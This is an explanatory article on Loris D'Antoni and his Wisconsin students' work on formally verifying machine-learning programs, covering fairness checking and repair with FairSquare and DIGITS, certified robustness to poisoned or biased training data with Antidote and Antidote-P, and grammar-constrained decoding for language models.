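# Loris D'Antoni's collaborators and students in verified machine learning

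## The Wisconsin group and the method it shared

Loris D'Antoni is a computer scientist who works on programming languages and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program will do. From 2016, as a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he applied those methods to machine learning with his colleague Aws Albarghouthi. Developers usually test a learned model by counting how many examples it gets right from a set held back from training. A high count is weak evidence about untested cases, which matters because organisations now use such models in hiring, medical diagnosis and malware detection. D'Antoni, Albarghouthi and their students worked on *verification*, which means proving by computation that a program has a stated property for every case in a specified set.

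Three doctoral students were first authors of much of this work. Samuel Drews worked first on fairness and then on tampered training data. Anna Meyer studied training data that is wrong or biased even though no one has tampered with it, and Yuhao Zhang built models that keep their predictions when someone alters the input or the training set.

### The people

D'Antoni comes from a village in northern Italy and studied at the University of Turin. His advisor there, the theoretical computer scientist Mariangiola Dezani, introduced him to researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, where he earned his doctorate in 2015. He then spent nine years on the Wisconsin faculty and moved to UC San Diego in 2024 (UC San Diego, *Great Department, Great People!*, 2025). He arrived as an associate professor and is now a full professor, according to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*. At Wisconsin, he and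 Albarghouthi belonged to madPL, the university's programming-languages group.

Both advised Drews, who defended the dissertation *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation* in December 2020. It presents three tools: FairSquare, which checks whether a decision program is fair; DIGITS, which repairs programs that are not; and Antidote, which checks whether tampered training data could have changed a decision tree's prediction (Drews, 2020).

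Zhang came from Peking University in August 2019, after writing an undergraduate thesis on numerical bugs in deep-learning programs. Zhang's CV names the same two advisers. Zhang's dissertation of April 2024, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, applies one proof technique to every stage of building a model, from the code to the finished classifier. A3T and ARC deal with text classifiers whose input someone has altered. PECAN, like the earlier BagFlip, defends against *data poisoning*, which means tampering with training data to influence the trained model's predictions.

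Meyer graduated from Carleton College in Minnesota and worked for two years as a software developer before starting her doctorate, according to Carleton's *Welcome New Faculty* (2025). Her dissertation, *Robustness to Multiplicity in the Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), starts from the fact that several models can perform about equally well overall and still give different predictions for the same person. One source of these differences is the data. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni ask what range of predictions would result if one could train on every hypothetical unbiased version of a dataset. She had earlier extended Antidote to biased data in a tool called Antidote-P.

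The publication years below follow the online bibliography *Loris D'Antoni*.

| Student | Years at Wisconsin | Main work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Drews | about 2015 to 2020 | FairSquare (2017), DIGITS (2017, 2019), Antidote (2020) | Facebook, in madPL's list of alumni |
| Yuhao Zhang | 2019 to 2024 | A3T (2020), ARC (2021), BagFlip (2022), PECAN (2023) | Applied scientist at Amazon Q Developer, on Zhang's own page |
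| Anna Meyer | PhD 2025 | Antidote-P (2021), *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) | Assistant professor at Carleton College since 2025 |

### A learned model is a program

When a user reports a bad output in ordinary software, a developer traces the input through the code to the faulty line, fixes it, and adds a test to catch the bug if it returns. This routine doesn't work for learned models. Drews recalls that in 2015 users found Google Photos labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. Developers had no faulty line to find, and for years Google's remedy was to stop using the label. Adding more photographs of Black people to the training set might well have helped, but nobody could have been certain that this had removed the fault.

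Drews's response is that the model and the algorithm that trains it are "ultimately still programs", so the existing theory of program correctness applies to both. That theory goes back to Tony Hoare's work of 1969, which states correctness as a triple:

$$\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$$

If the precondition $P$ holds and the program $C$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards. Drews illustrates it with a trick for swapping two numbers without a spare variable:

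$$x := x \oplus y;\quad y := x \oplus y;\quad x := x \oplus y$$

The number $a \oplus b$ has a 1 in exactly the bit positions where $a$ and $b$ differ. If $x=5$ and $y=3$ at the start, the first step sets $x$ to 6, the second sets $y$ to 5, and the third sets $x$ to 3. This run tests only one pair of numbers, while the triple with precondition $x=c_1, y=c_2$ and postcondition $x=c_2, y=c_1$ covers every pair. Its proof needs little more than the fact that $a \oplus b \oplus b = a$.

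Drews writes two triples for machine learning in plain English. In the first, the precondition is that "an attacker has bounded power", the program is "I use machine learning", and the postcondition is that the model is unaffected. In the second, the precondition is demographic information about society, the program uses machine learning to make hiring decisions, and the postcondition is that the decisions are fair.

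Neither triple is yet in a form a computer can check. In the attack triple, the program is the learning algorithm followed by the model it produces, and "bounded power" has to become a *threat model*, which specifies what an attacker may change and by how much (for example, up to ten planted training examples). In the hiring triple, the precondition is a probability distribution over applicants. Under the common definition of fairness that compares how often different groups get a good outcome, the postcondition is therefore a claim about rates in a whole population, so a proof has to compute probabilities rather than follow one applicant through the program.

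For the attack triple, Drews narrows "the model is unaffected" to a single prediction. *Pointwise robustness* is the property that the prediction for one given input stays the same under every allowed change. When the attacker changes the input itself, and $S(x)$ is the set of allowed variants of an input $x$, the model $M$ is robust at $x$ if

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

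When the attacker changes the training data, the learning algorithm $L$ enters the formula. Write $L(T)$ for the model that $L$ produces from the training set $T$, and $\Delta(T)$ for all the training sets that the developer might have had without the tampering. The prediction for $x$ is robust if

$$L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) \quad \text{for every } T' \in \Delta(T).$$

Robustness is a modest property. A proof for one loan applicant doesn't establish anything about the next, and a robust prediction can still be wrong, because robustness only requires the prediction to be the same every time.

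### One run for many cases

Checking the last formula by training a model on every set in $\Delta(T)$ is feasible only for tiny datasets. The group's main alternative was *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. It runs a program once on a compact description of many inputs, so that the result covers everything the program could do on any of them. The simplest description is an interval, which replaces a number with a lower and an upper bound.

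An example from Drews's dissertation uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and predicts the commonest label among the training examples at the end of each branch. Nine training examples reach one branch, seven white and two black, so the tree gives white a probability of 7/9, or about 0.78. Suppose an attacker may have planted up to two of the nine. The bounds take two lines:

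- If both planted examples were white, the probability without them is $5/7 \approx 0.71$.
- If both were black, it is $7/7 = 1$.

There are 46 ways to remove none, one or two of nine examples, and the interval $[0.71, 1]$ covers them all. Every value in it is above one half, so the branch predicts white in all 46 cases. (A proof about the whole tree also has to allow for the chance that, without the planted examples, the learner would have asked a different question at the top.)

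Because the interval contains every value that could really occur, a property that holds across the interval holds in reality. A method like this is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true. But the interval may also contain values that could never occur. If a program sets $y := x$ and then $z := x - y$, for any $x$ between 0 and 1, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only that $x$ and $y$ each lie in $[0,1]$, not that they are equal, so it puts $z$ in $[-1,1]$ and cannot prove even that $z$ is below one half. Such a method is *incomplete*, meaning that it fails to prove some true properties. If a sound but incomplete tool proves 60% of a model's predictions robust, the true share is at least 60% and may be much higher.

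Richer descriptions recover some of the lost precision but usually take more computation. In work on numerical bugs, Zhang combined intervals with linear equations between variables, such as the $x = y$ needed in the subtraction example. Much of the work in this area is finding a description precise enough to prove something useful and efficient enough to compute with.

Other researchers were proving properties of learned models before the Wisconsin group. Drews credits Gehr and colleagues (2018), Katz and colleagues (2017) and others with verifying neural networks against changed inputs, such as a picture of a cat that an attacker alters slightly until the network calls it a zebra. That research has continued separately from the Wisconsin group's work. A team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois (a different researcher from Yuhao Zhang) develops a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which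 won the field's international competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

All of those proofs take the trained network as fixed. Drews knew of no technique before Antidote that could prove a given learning algorithm robust to changes in a given training set. This problem is harder because there are so many possible training sets, and because a learner is a more complicated program than the model it produces, since it computes measures such as entropy over the whole dataset and makes choices that depend on them. Later the group tried to cover both kinds of change at once. *Certifying Robustness* (Albarghouthi and Zhang, 2023), a talk at a verification workshop, described methods that give guarantees for training and use together.

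### D'Antoni's work since the move

At San Diego, D'Antoni has turned to the related problem of making a language model produce only output that meets a formal rule. He still aims for a guarantee, but the method enforces the postcondition during generation, so the output needs no verification afterwards. In *Aligning Code-Generating Models with Formal Specifications*, a project summary for the US National Science Foundation, D'Antoni, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Polikarpova (2024) argue that language models for code now have millions of users and "need to be aligned with specs". By alignment they mean only that the code does what a user's formal specification requires. D'Antoni told UC San Diego that his work "affects people directly, by empowering them to write code more efficiently."

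A language model writes one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed, such as valid programs in some language or valid JSON. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), by Geng and colleagues, described the basic method for making a model's output follow a grammar before D'Antoni's group worked on it. At each step, a parser identifies the tokens that could still lead to a well-formed string. The decoder then sets the probability of every other token to zero, called masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

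A model's tokens do not always line up with the units of a grammar. If the grammar's units are *B* (an "a" followed by some b's) and *C* (an "a" followed by some c's), the single token "aba" finishes a *B* and begins a unit that could be either. Existing tools that handled this mismatch took more than half an hour to prepare for each grammar, or more than a second to process each token. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, build a table in advance that lists the sequences of units that could follow for each token and each state of the text so far. Their tool prepares a grammar 17.71 times faster on average than comparable tools and needs 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The faster preparation matters most when the grammar changes with every task.

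Speed does nothing for a second difficulty, which is that masking distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a model opens with token A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that after A it goes on to produce something valid in only 1% of cases, against 90% after B. Of all the valid outputs the model would write unaided, about 9% begin with A. Masking leaves both openings available, since each can lead to a valid string, so 90% of the masked outputs begin with A. The decoder then forces them down continuations the model thought very unlikely. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. The right probability for the next token $v$ after a prefix $s$ is

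$$p(v \mid s)\cdot\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)},$$

where $h$ is the chance that the model, left alone, would complete the text validly. In the example this gives $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.099$, or about 0.09, for token A. The trouble is that nobody knows $h$ in advance, and computing it exactly would mean exploring every possible continuation.

Park, D'Antoni and three colleagues proposed estimating $h$ in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (NeurIPS 2024). Their algorithm starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as its samples reach dead ends, so that its outputs move towards the correct proportions. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) builds on the crudest correct method, which is to let the model write freely and discard any output that breaks the rules. That method preserves the proportions but wastes most of the computation when valid outputs are rare.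 To reduce this waste, the new version records each continuation that failed and removes its probability from later draws. Its intended uses include fuzzing, where engineers try to make a program crash by feeding it large numbers of varied, valid inputs.

Later papers try to change what the model or the filter learns. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps applying the mask during reinforcement learning and rewards whole outputs, so that the model adapts to the constraint. Because a model's errors cluster, *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) can learn filters from a small sample of the model's outputs, labeled valid or invalid.

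How much the distortion matters in practice is less clear than these papers might suggest, partly because of D'Antoni's own work. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how far accuracy falls when a user asks for an answer in JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown. Accuracy fell substantially on open-weight models, but most of the drop appeared as soon as the prompt requested the format, before any masking, and biased sampling accounted for only a fraction. Letting the model reason in free text and reformat the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss, and most recent closed models showed little or no loss.

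## Checking whether a decision program is fair, and repairing one that is not

To check a hiring program, FairSquare takes three inputs: the program, a description of who applies, and a definition of fairness written as arithmetic.

### Stating the problem

The description of the applicants is a *population model*, a small probabilistic program that generates imaginary people. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, use one with three attributes:

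- Ethnicity is a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Anyone above 10 belongs to the protected minority, which makes up about 16% of applicants.
- College rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and a lower rank is better. The model adds 5 to the rank of every minority applicant.
- Years of experience have mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

The model is crude, since it gives a few people negative years of experience, but it is enough to show the method. The decision program does not use ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5, so a graduate of the 20th-ranked college needs more than 15 years of experience.

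*Group fairness* requires that the protected group receive the good outcome at nearly the same rate as everyone else. The version used here follows a recommendation of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{not minority}]} > 1-\varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets how large a shortfall is tolerable. An employer may object that the ratio counts people who could not do the job, and a variant compares only qualified applicants:

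$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{minority and qualified}]}{\Pr[\text{hired} \mid \text{not minority and qualified}]} > 1-\varepsilon$$

Individual fairness instead requires similar people to receive similar outcomes, so a checker has to compare two runs of the program. Definitions of fairness can conflict. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that when the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another, a program generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive predictions across the groups. FairSquare lets the user choose the definition.

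In the example, the program hires about 18.6% of majority applicants and 9.0% of minority applicants. The ratio is about 0.48, far below the 0.9 required when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The disparity arises because the program uses college rank, which is correlated with ethnicity, even though ethnicity itself is not an input.

Albarghouthi and colleagues fix the program by hand, multiplying years of experience by five before subtracting the rank. The hiring rates become about 86.8% and 82.4%, and their ratio of 0.95 passes the fairness test. But the new program hires 86% of all applicants, up from 17%, so it is of little use to an employer with a fixed number of vacancies.

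### How FairSquare reaches a verdict

Textbook formulas for the normal distribution are enough to solve this example, but they rarely suffice for a trained classifier. FairSquare's general method starts by turning the population model and the decision program into a single logical formula. For the event "hired and not in the minority", the formula simplifies to

$$\text{ethnicity} \le 10 \;\text{ and }\; (\text{rank} \le 5 \;\text{ or }\; \text{years} - \text{rank} > -5).$$

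Each possible applicant is a point in a space with three dimensions, and the formula marks out a region $\varphi$ of that space. The probability of the event is the volume of the region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is:

$$\Pr[\text{hired and not minority}] = \int_{\varphi} p_{\text{ethnicity}}\; p_{\text{rank}}\; p_{\text{years}}$$

Here each $p$ is the probability density of one attribute. The region has a slanted face, where experience trades off against rank, and in general no formula gives the integral over such a shape. A box with straight sides is easy, because its weight is the product of three one-dimensional probabilities. Two boxes that fit inside the region are:

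- rank at most 5, with any experience: $0.841 \times 0.023 \times 1 \approx 0.019$
- rank between 5 and 15, with more than 10 years: $0.841 \times 0.136 \times 0.5 \approx 0.057$

Together they give a lower bound of 0.076 on the probability. The true value is about 0.156, and adding ever smaller boxes along the slanted face raises this bound toward the true value. Filling the space outside the region in the same way gives an upper bound.

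FairSquare uses a constraint solver called Z3 to find the boxes. A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each attribute, such that every point between the limits satisfies the formula and the box does not overlap earlier ones. With only these constraints, the solver might endlessly return thin boxes that contain almost none of the population. FairSquare therefore approximates each bell curve by a step function with five steps, which the solver can handle, and requires each box to exceed a minimum weight. It lowers the minimum when no such box remains, and it extends each box as far as the region allows.

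The bounds on the probabilities give bounds on the fairness ratio. FairSquare stops with a proof of fairness once the lower bound passes the threshold $1-\varepsilon$, or with a proof of unfairness once the upper bound falls below it. Drews shows that FairSquare always stops eventually unless the true ratio equals the threshold exactly, in which case the bounds may keep tightening around the threshold forever without excluding either answer. If the ratio is close to the threshold but not equal to it, FairSquare may take a very long time to stop.

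Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness as a Program Property* that an outside party can check the result by recomputing the boxes. But a long list of boxes doesn't show a developer what is wrong with the program, which Drews names as a weakness.

To test FairSquare, Drews trained eleven classifiers on a public dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They were decision trees, small neural networks and support vector machines (here, classifiers that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff). He added two versions edited to favour women. Each of the 13 programs was tested with three population models, making 39 problems. One model treated the attributes as independent, and the other two were Bayesian networks, which let one attribute depend on another. A program counted as fair if women received the high-income prediction at more than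 0.85 times the rate for men.

FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within the 900-second limit, proving 21 programs fair and 11 unfair. The failures involved the two largest support vector machines and a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units. Two earlier tools that also give exact guarantees did worse. On the first Bayesian network, FairSquare solved 11 of 13 problems, while PSI, which looks for closed-form solutions, and a 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues solved three each, all decision trees. Neither solved any on the second. The 2013 tool did better on programs with thousands of possible paths. It handled three of these within two hours each, while FairSquare did not get past its preparatory step in that time.

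### Repairing an unfair program

Once FairSquare has proved a program unfair, the developer needs a version that passes and otherwise behaves as much like the original as possible. DIGITS, short for distribution-guided inductive synthesis, searches for one in five steps:

1. Draw a sample of people from the population model.
2. Pick a labeling, meaning a yes or a no for each person in the sample.
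3. Ask a constraint solver for new constants (the weights and cutoffs in the original program) that produce this labeling.
4. Check whether the resulting program is fair, and estimate how often it disagrees with the original.
5. Repeat for other labelings and larger samples, keeping the fair program that disagrees least.

During the search DIGITS uses quick estimates for the fourth step, and FairSquare verifies the final answer.

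For example, a program might accept numbers up to 0.3 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it is required to accept at least half of them. If the sample is 0.4 and 0.6, rejecting both leaves the faulty program unchanged. Accepting both might give a cutoff of 1, which is correct but changes 70% of decisions. Accepting only 0.4 might give a cutoff of 0.55, which is correct and changes 25%. No cutoff accepts 0.6 and rejects 0.4. The best possible repair is a cutoff of 0.5, and further samples between 0.5 and 0.55 would bring the search closer to it.

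The search is feasible because DIGITS can skip labelings that no program fits. It extends labelings one person at a time, and when no program fits the first few labels, it skips every labeling that begins with them. For a decision tree with 16 conditionals and a sample of 50 people, there are about $10^{15}$ labelings, of which 1,903 matched any program. Drews proves that for program families of this kind, the number of solver calls grows only polynomially with the sample size.

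The convergence guarantee requires a correct program with a margin, meaning that every program disagreeing with it on at most a small share of inputs is also correct. Given a large enough sample, DIGITS will then, with high probability, find a correct program as close to that one as the user likes. The best repair usually has no margin because it only just meets the requirement. In that case, the result is near-optimal only if programs with a margin exist close to the best one.

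Drews gave DIGITS ten minutes on each of 18 repair problems, made from six unfair classifiers by varying how many constants DIGITS could change. It found a repair every time, altering between 3% and about 20% of decisions. Letting it change more constants often made the repair worse. When it could change all five constants of one support vector machine, it processed only 10 samples and altered 19.7% of decisions, compared with 83 samples and 4.0% when it could change only two.

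A faster variant, τ-DIGITS, skips labelings that differ too much from the original program's answers. Each time it finds a correct program, it tightens the limit, since any program further from the original would be a worse repair. It reached samples 2.4 times as large on average and found better repairs on 10 of the 18 problems. Both versions handle only yes-or-no decisions, and the test programs, including their population models, were at most 100 lines long.

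### Trading certainty for speed

FairSquare's running time depends on the internal structure of the program, which rules out large neural networks. VeriFair, the tool presented in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019), avoids this problem because it does not analyze the classifier's structure. It samples people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and counts the outcomes for each group. It stops when the threshold falls outside the margin of error around the ratio.

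An ordinary margin of error assumes that someone fixed the sample size in advance. VeriFair decides after every sample whether to continue, so it uses a wider margin that holds at any stopping time. After $n$ samples, an estimated rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{3}{5}\log(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{5}{9}\log(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true rate, except with probability $\delta$. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, near-certainty is cheap. Bastani and colleagues set the chance of a wrong verdict at $10^{-10}$, which gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points after 10,000 samples. Accepting a 5% chance of error would only shrink it to 2.6.

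They ran both tools on FairSquare's 39 problems. VeriFair finished every problem within 200 seconds and was faster on 30. FairSquare timed out on four, fewer than in Drews's own tests, which used a different machine. The table shows the range of times in seconds.

| Classifier | Population model | VeriFair | FairSquare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 14 conditionals | Independent | 120.4 | 4.1 |
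| Decision tree, 44 conditionals | First Bayesian network | 17.5 | 353.2 |
| Support vector machine, 5 features | Second Bayesian network | 3.8 | 496.7 |
| Neural network, 3 inputs | Second Bayesian network | 110.9 | over 900 |

Even the first row mostly reflects slow Python code. Rewritten in C++, the same problem took VeriFair 0.40 seconds.

VeriFair also checked a pair of neural networks with 16 million parameters in total, one that generated sketches of dogs and one that recognised them. In about ten minutes it found that the recogniser was unfair to people outside the United States, whose sketches it recognised at roughly 0.59 times the American rate. When Bastani and colleagues set the fairness threshold to that ratio, VeriFair was still running after 96 hours, so it has the same difficulty as FairSquare when the ratio is very close to the threshold.

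VeriFair is the better tool for most users, because a one-in-ten-billion chance of error is negligible compared with the doubt about whether the population model is right. FairSquare's remaining advantage is that it produces a proof someone else can check without repeating the sampling.

Later work has also made exact methods faster. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a verifier that solved four more of FairSquare's neural-network problems than FairSquare did. On the problems both solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. But these networks are very small, and the 2026 survey still lists size as a limit for formal fairness verifiers.

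Other recent tools check individual fairness. Fairify either proves it for a trained neural network or returns a pair of similar people whom the network treats differently. According to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), Fairify cannot rank those pairs by seriousness. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) provides the guarantee through training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same repair task as DIGITS for much larger models.

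### Who writes the population model?

The chief objection to this approach is that a proof of group fairness is only as reliable as the population model behind it. In Drews's own results, FairSquare proved eleven programs fair when the attributes were independent, but six of those eleven were unfair under a Bayesian network.

The hiring example is just as sensitive. The original program fails because the model puts minority applicants five places lower in college rank. With a gap of half a place it would pass, at a ratio of about 0.94, and with a gap of one place it would fail, at 0.88. Few people could confidently say which of those gaps is right for a given employer. The repaired program is much less sensitive, passing for any gap up to about nine places. It seems better to run the verifier over a range of plausible models than on just one.

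Albarghouthi and colleagues answered the objection in 2016 by pointing out that measuring fairness on a dataset, the usual alternative, has the same weakness, since the dataset may not represent the population either. They proposed that a government agency publish an official population model, built for example from census data, and that organisations making consequential decisions test their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing a flattering model and let critics inspect the assumptions. It would not make the model accurate for any particular employer, because job applicants are not a random sample of the census.

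Measuring fairness is harder for outside auditors. *P2NIA* (2025) describes access to the input distribution as "a strong prerequisite" that auditors working without the company's cooperation are unlikely to meet. VeriFair partly solves this problem because it needs only a stream of people and can run on real applicants as they arrive. But an unfair program may then make real decisions until the evidence against it is strong enough.

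*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a held-out dataset instead of a population model. It certifies a program when the confidence interval for the difference between groups contains zero. A small dataset gives a wide interval, which is more likely to contain zero, so the certificate is weak evidence of fairness unless the dataset is large. The method also assumes that the records are accurate. Drews made the same assumption in deriving all three population models from the income dataset that trained the classifiers, so any error in those records could affect both the program and the test of its fairness.

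## Checking whether flawed training data could have changed a prediction

Training records can be wrong because someone tampered with them, or because the people who collected them made mistakes or were biased. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that checks whether tampering could have changed a decision tree's prediction, one input at a time.

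### What the attacker may do

Antidote's threat model is that up to $n$ points in the training set $T$ may be the attacker's. Nobody knows which points these are, or whether there are any. Without the attack the developer would have had $T$ minus those points, so the sets to check are

$$\Delta_n(T)=\{\,T'\subseteq T : |T\setminus T'|\le n\,\},$$

which means every dataset that results from removing at most $n$ points from $T$. The prediction is robust if all of them yield it. This model suits data from crowdsourcing or public repositories, where outsiders can contribute examples. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits or deletes honest records.

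With 1,000 training points and $n=10$, there are about $10^{23}$ such datasets. Antidote represents all of them with the pair $(T,n)$ and runs the learning algorithm once on that pair.

### Following one path

An ordinary learner builds a whole tree, but a single input only ever travels down one path from the top to the end of a branch. Drews and colleagues therefore rewrote the learner so that it builds that path and nothing else:

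1. Stop if all the remaining training points have the same label.
2. Score every available question and choose the one with the lowest score.
3. Keep the training points that fall on the same side of the question as the input, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat up to a depth limit, then predict the commonest label among the points that remain.

The score measures how mixed the labels are after the split. If a fraction $p_i$ of the points in a group have label $i$, the group's impurity is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero when all the labels are the same. The score is the sum of the two sides' impurities, each multiplied by the number of points on that side.

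Antidote runs the same steps on pairs. When it keeps the points on one side of a question, $T$ shrinks but $n$ usually stays the same, because all of the attacker's points might be on that side. It computes shares and scores as intervals, and reports a proof if the lower bound on one label's share exceeds the upper bound on every other label's.

### The 13-point example

The nine-point branch used earlier to illustrate intervals belongs to a tree that Drews and colleagues train on 13 numbers. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The best single question is whether a number is at most 10. It leaves seven white and two black points on one side and four black points on the other, for a score of 3.1. (Cutting at 11 instead would score 4.2.)

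Suppose the input is 5 and the attacker may have planted up to two points. Brute force means training 92 trees, one on the full set, 13 on the sets with one point missing and 78 on the sets with two missing. If the cut at 10 is settled, the earlier interval for white, 5/7 to 1, covers all 92 trees without training them. Black's share is at most 2/7, so the answer is white whichever points the attacker planted.

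Removing up to two of the nine points leaves 5 to 7 white points among 7 to 9 in total. Dividing one range by the other bounds the white proportion between 5/9 and 1, but this is too loose. Removing two white points also reduces the total to 7, so the proportion can't fall below 5/7. Antidote's implementation uses this tighter bound.

But the example assumes the cut is already chosen, which the tool cannot do. The tool computes a score interval for every possible cut, finds the interval with the lowest upper bound, and keeps every cut whose interval overlaps that one. The interval for the cut at 10 runs from 0 to about 5.1. The interval for a cut at 4 starts at about 1.3, so the tool keeps that cut too, and under it neither colour is certain to win. By the published rules, the result for this toy problem would therefore be "not proved", even though all 92 trees predict white.

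The true scores are further apart. Across the 92 cases, the cut at 10 never scores above 3.1 and the cut at 4 never scores below 4. Antidote's intervals are wider partly because the calculation allows two planted points on *each* side of a cut, and partly because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the white and black shares adding up to one.

When several questions remain possible, Antidote has to track all of them, which it can do in two ways. The fast version merges the resulting datasets into one pair, which can be very imprecise. In one example, the input is 4, one point may be planted, and the learner might cut at either 3 or 4. One cut leaves the points 0 to 4, and the other leaves 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The merged pair has nine points, and $n$ rises from 1 to 5 because recovering either group requires removing the four points that belong only to the other. The precise version keeps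 the two pairs separate. It proves more but needs more time and memory, since the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### What Antidote could prove

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, the largest of which had 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. They tried to prove robustness for 100 test images, allowing up to one hour for each. A tree of depth 2 classified 97.6% of the full test set correctly. For 38 of the 100 images, Antidote proved that 64 poisoned points, about half a percent of the training set, could not have changed the prediction. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than $10^{174}$ training sets.

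Because Antidote is incomplete, the other 62 predictions may or may not be vulnerable.

The two versions were also compared on a simplified version of the data, with every pixel either black or white. At depth 3, again with 64 poisoned points, the precise version proved 52 images robust and the fast one 15. But the precise version took 32 seconds on average and used 1,650 megabytes of memory, compared with 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes for the fast one. Its average time also increased with depth, from 0.5 seconds at depth 2 to 933 seconds at depth 4.

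With the original greyscale pixels at depth 3, the precise version timed out on every image, even when only 0.05% of the training set (six or seven points) might be poisoned. There is only one way to split on a black-or-white pixel, but a greyscale pixel allows a different split between each pair of neighbouring values, and removing points creates new neighbours. This is a serious limit, because most tabular data includes numbers such as age or income.

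The results also depend on how clearly the tree separates the classes. On a small dataset of iris flowers, Antidote proved little at depth 1, because one branch held two species in equal numbers and a single training point could change which one the tree predicted. At depth 2, the tree could split that branch again, which made its predictions more stable.

The paper appeared at a programming-languages conference in June 2020, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* in shortened form in 2023. The reprint contrasts Antidote with defenses that change the training procedure and give a probabilistic guarantee for the new one. Antidote leaves the learner as it is, and its proofs hold with certainty. (The group's own BagFlip and PECAN also change the training.)

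### Data that is wrong without an attacker

Planted points are only one way for a dataset to be wrong. A survey may have skipped poor neighbourhoods, or managers may have marked women down. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended Antidote so that the user can describe such errors in a *bias model*, which states what errors the data may contain, how many, and in whose records. Their tool, Antidote-P, has three building blocks:

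- **Missing records:** up to $m$ records should be in the dataset but are not. They could have any values, so there may be infinitely many datasets to cover.
- **Flipped labels:** up to $l$ records have the wrong label.
- **Fake records:** up to $k$ records should not be there, which is Antidote's original threat model.

The user can limit each kind of error to a group, such as women with a negative evaluation, and can combine several kinds. Most of the algorithm carries over from Antidote. The main change is in how the share of each label becomes an interval. If $c$ of the $|T|$ records in a branch have a given label, the bounds for missing records and for flipped labels are

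$$\left[\frac{c}{|T|+m},\ \frac{c+m}{|T|+m}\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left[\frac{c-l}{|T|},\ \frac{c+l}{|T|}\right],$$

with the second interval cut off at 0 and 1.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hiring tree that splits applicants by test score. Five past applicants scored above the cutoff, and the employer hired four and rejected one, who was Black. With the split again held fixed, the table shows how a single error could change the share hired.

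| Possible error | Share hired |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| One missing record | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| One flipped label | 0.6 to 1 |
| One fake record | 0.75 to 1 |
| One Black applicant wrongly rejected | 0.8 to 1 |

Every interval lies above one half, so a new applicant on this branch gets a "hire" in every case. Of the three intervals that reach 1, the one in the last row is the narrowest, because the user has ruled out errors in the other direction.

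Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on a drug-use survey, census-style income records (Adult Income), and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which US defendants will reoffend. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that the tool certified when the stated share of the training set might be wrong.

| Dataset | Tree's accuracy | Flipped: 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | Missing: 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
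| Drug use | 76% | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| COMPAS | 64% | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| Adult Income | 83% | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory | 86.9 | 60.9 | out of memory |

Flipped labels do more damage than missing records because flipping a label is equivalent to removing a record and adding it back with the opposite label. More predictions can be certified as unaffected if the errors are restricted to one group. On COMPAS with 1% of labels flipped, the certified share rises from 3.0% to 24.2% if only Black defendants recorded as reoffending can have wrong labels.

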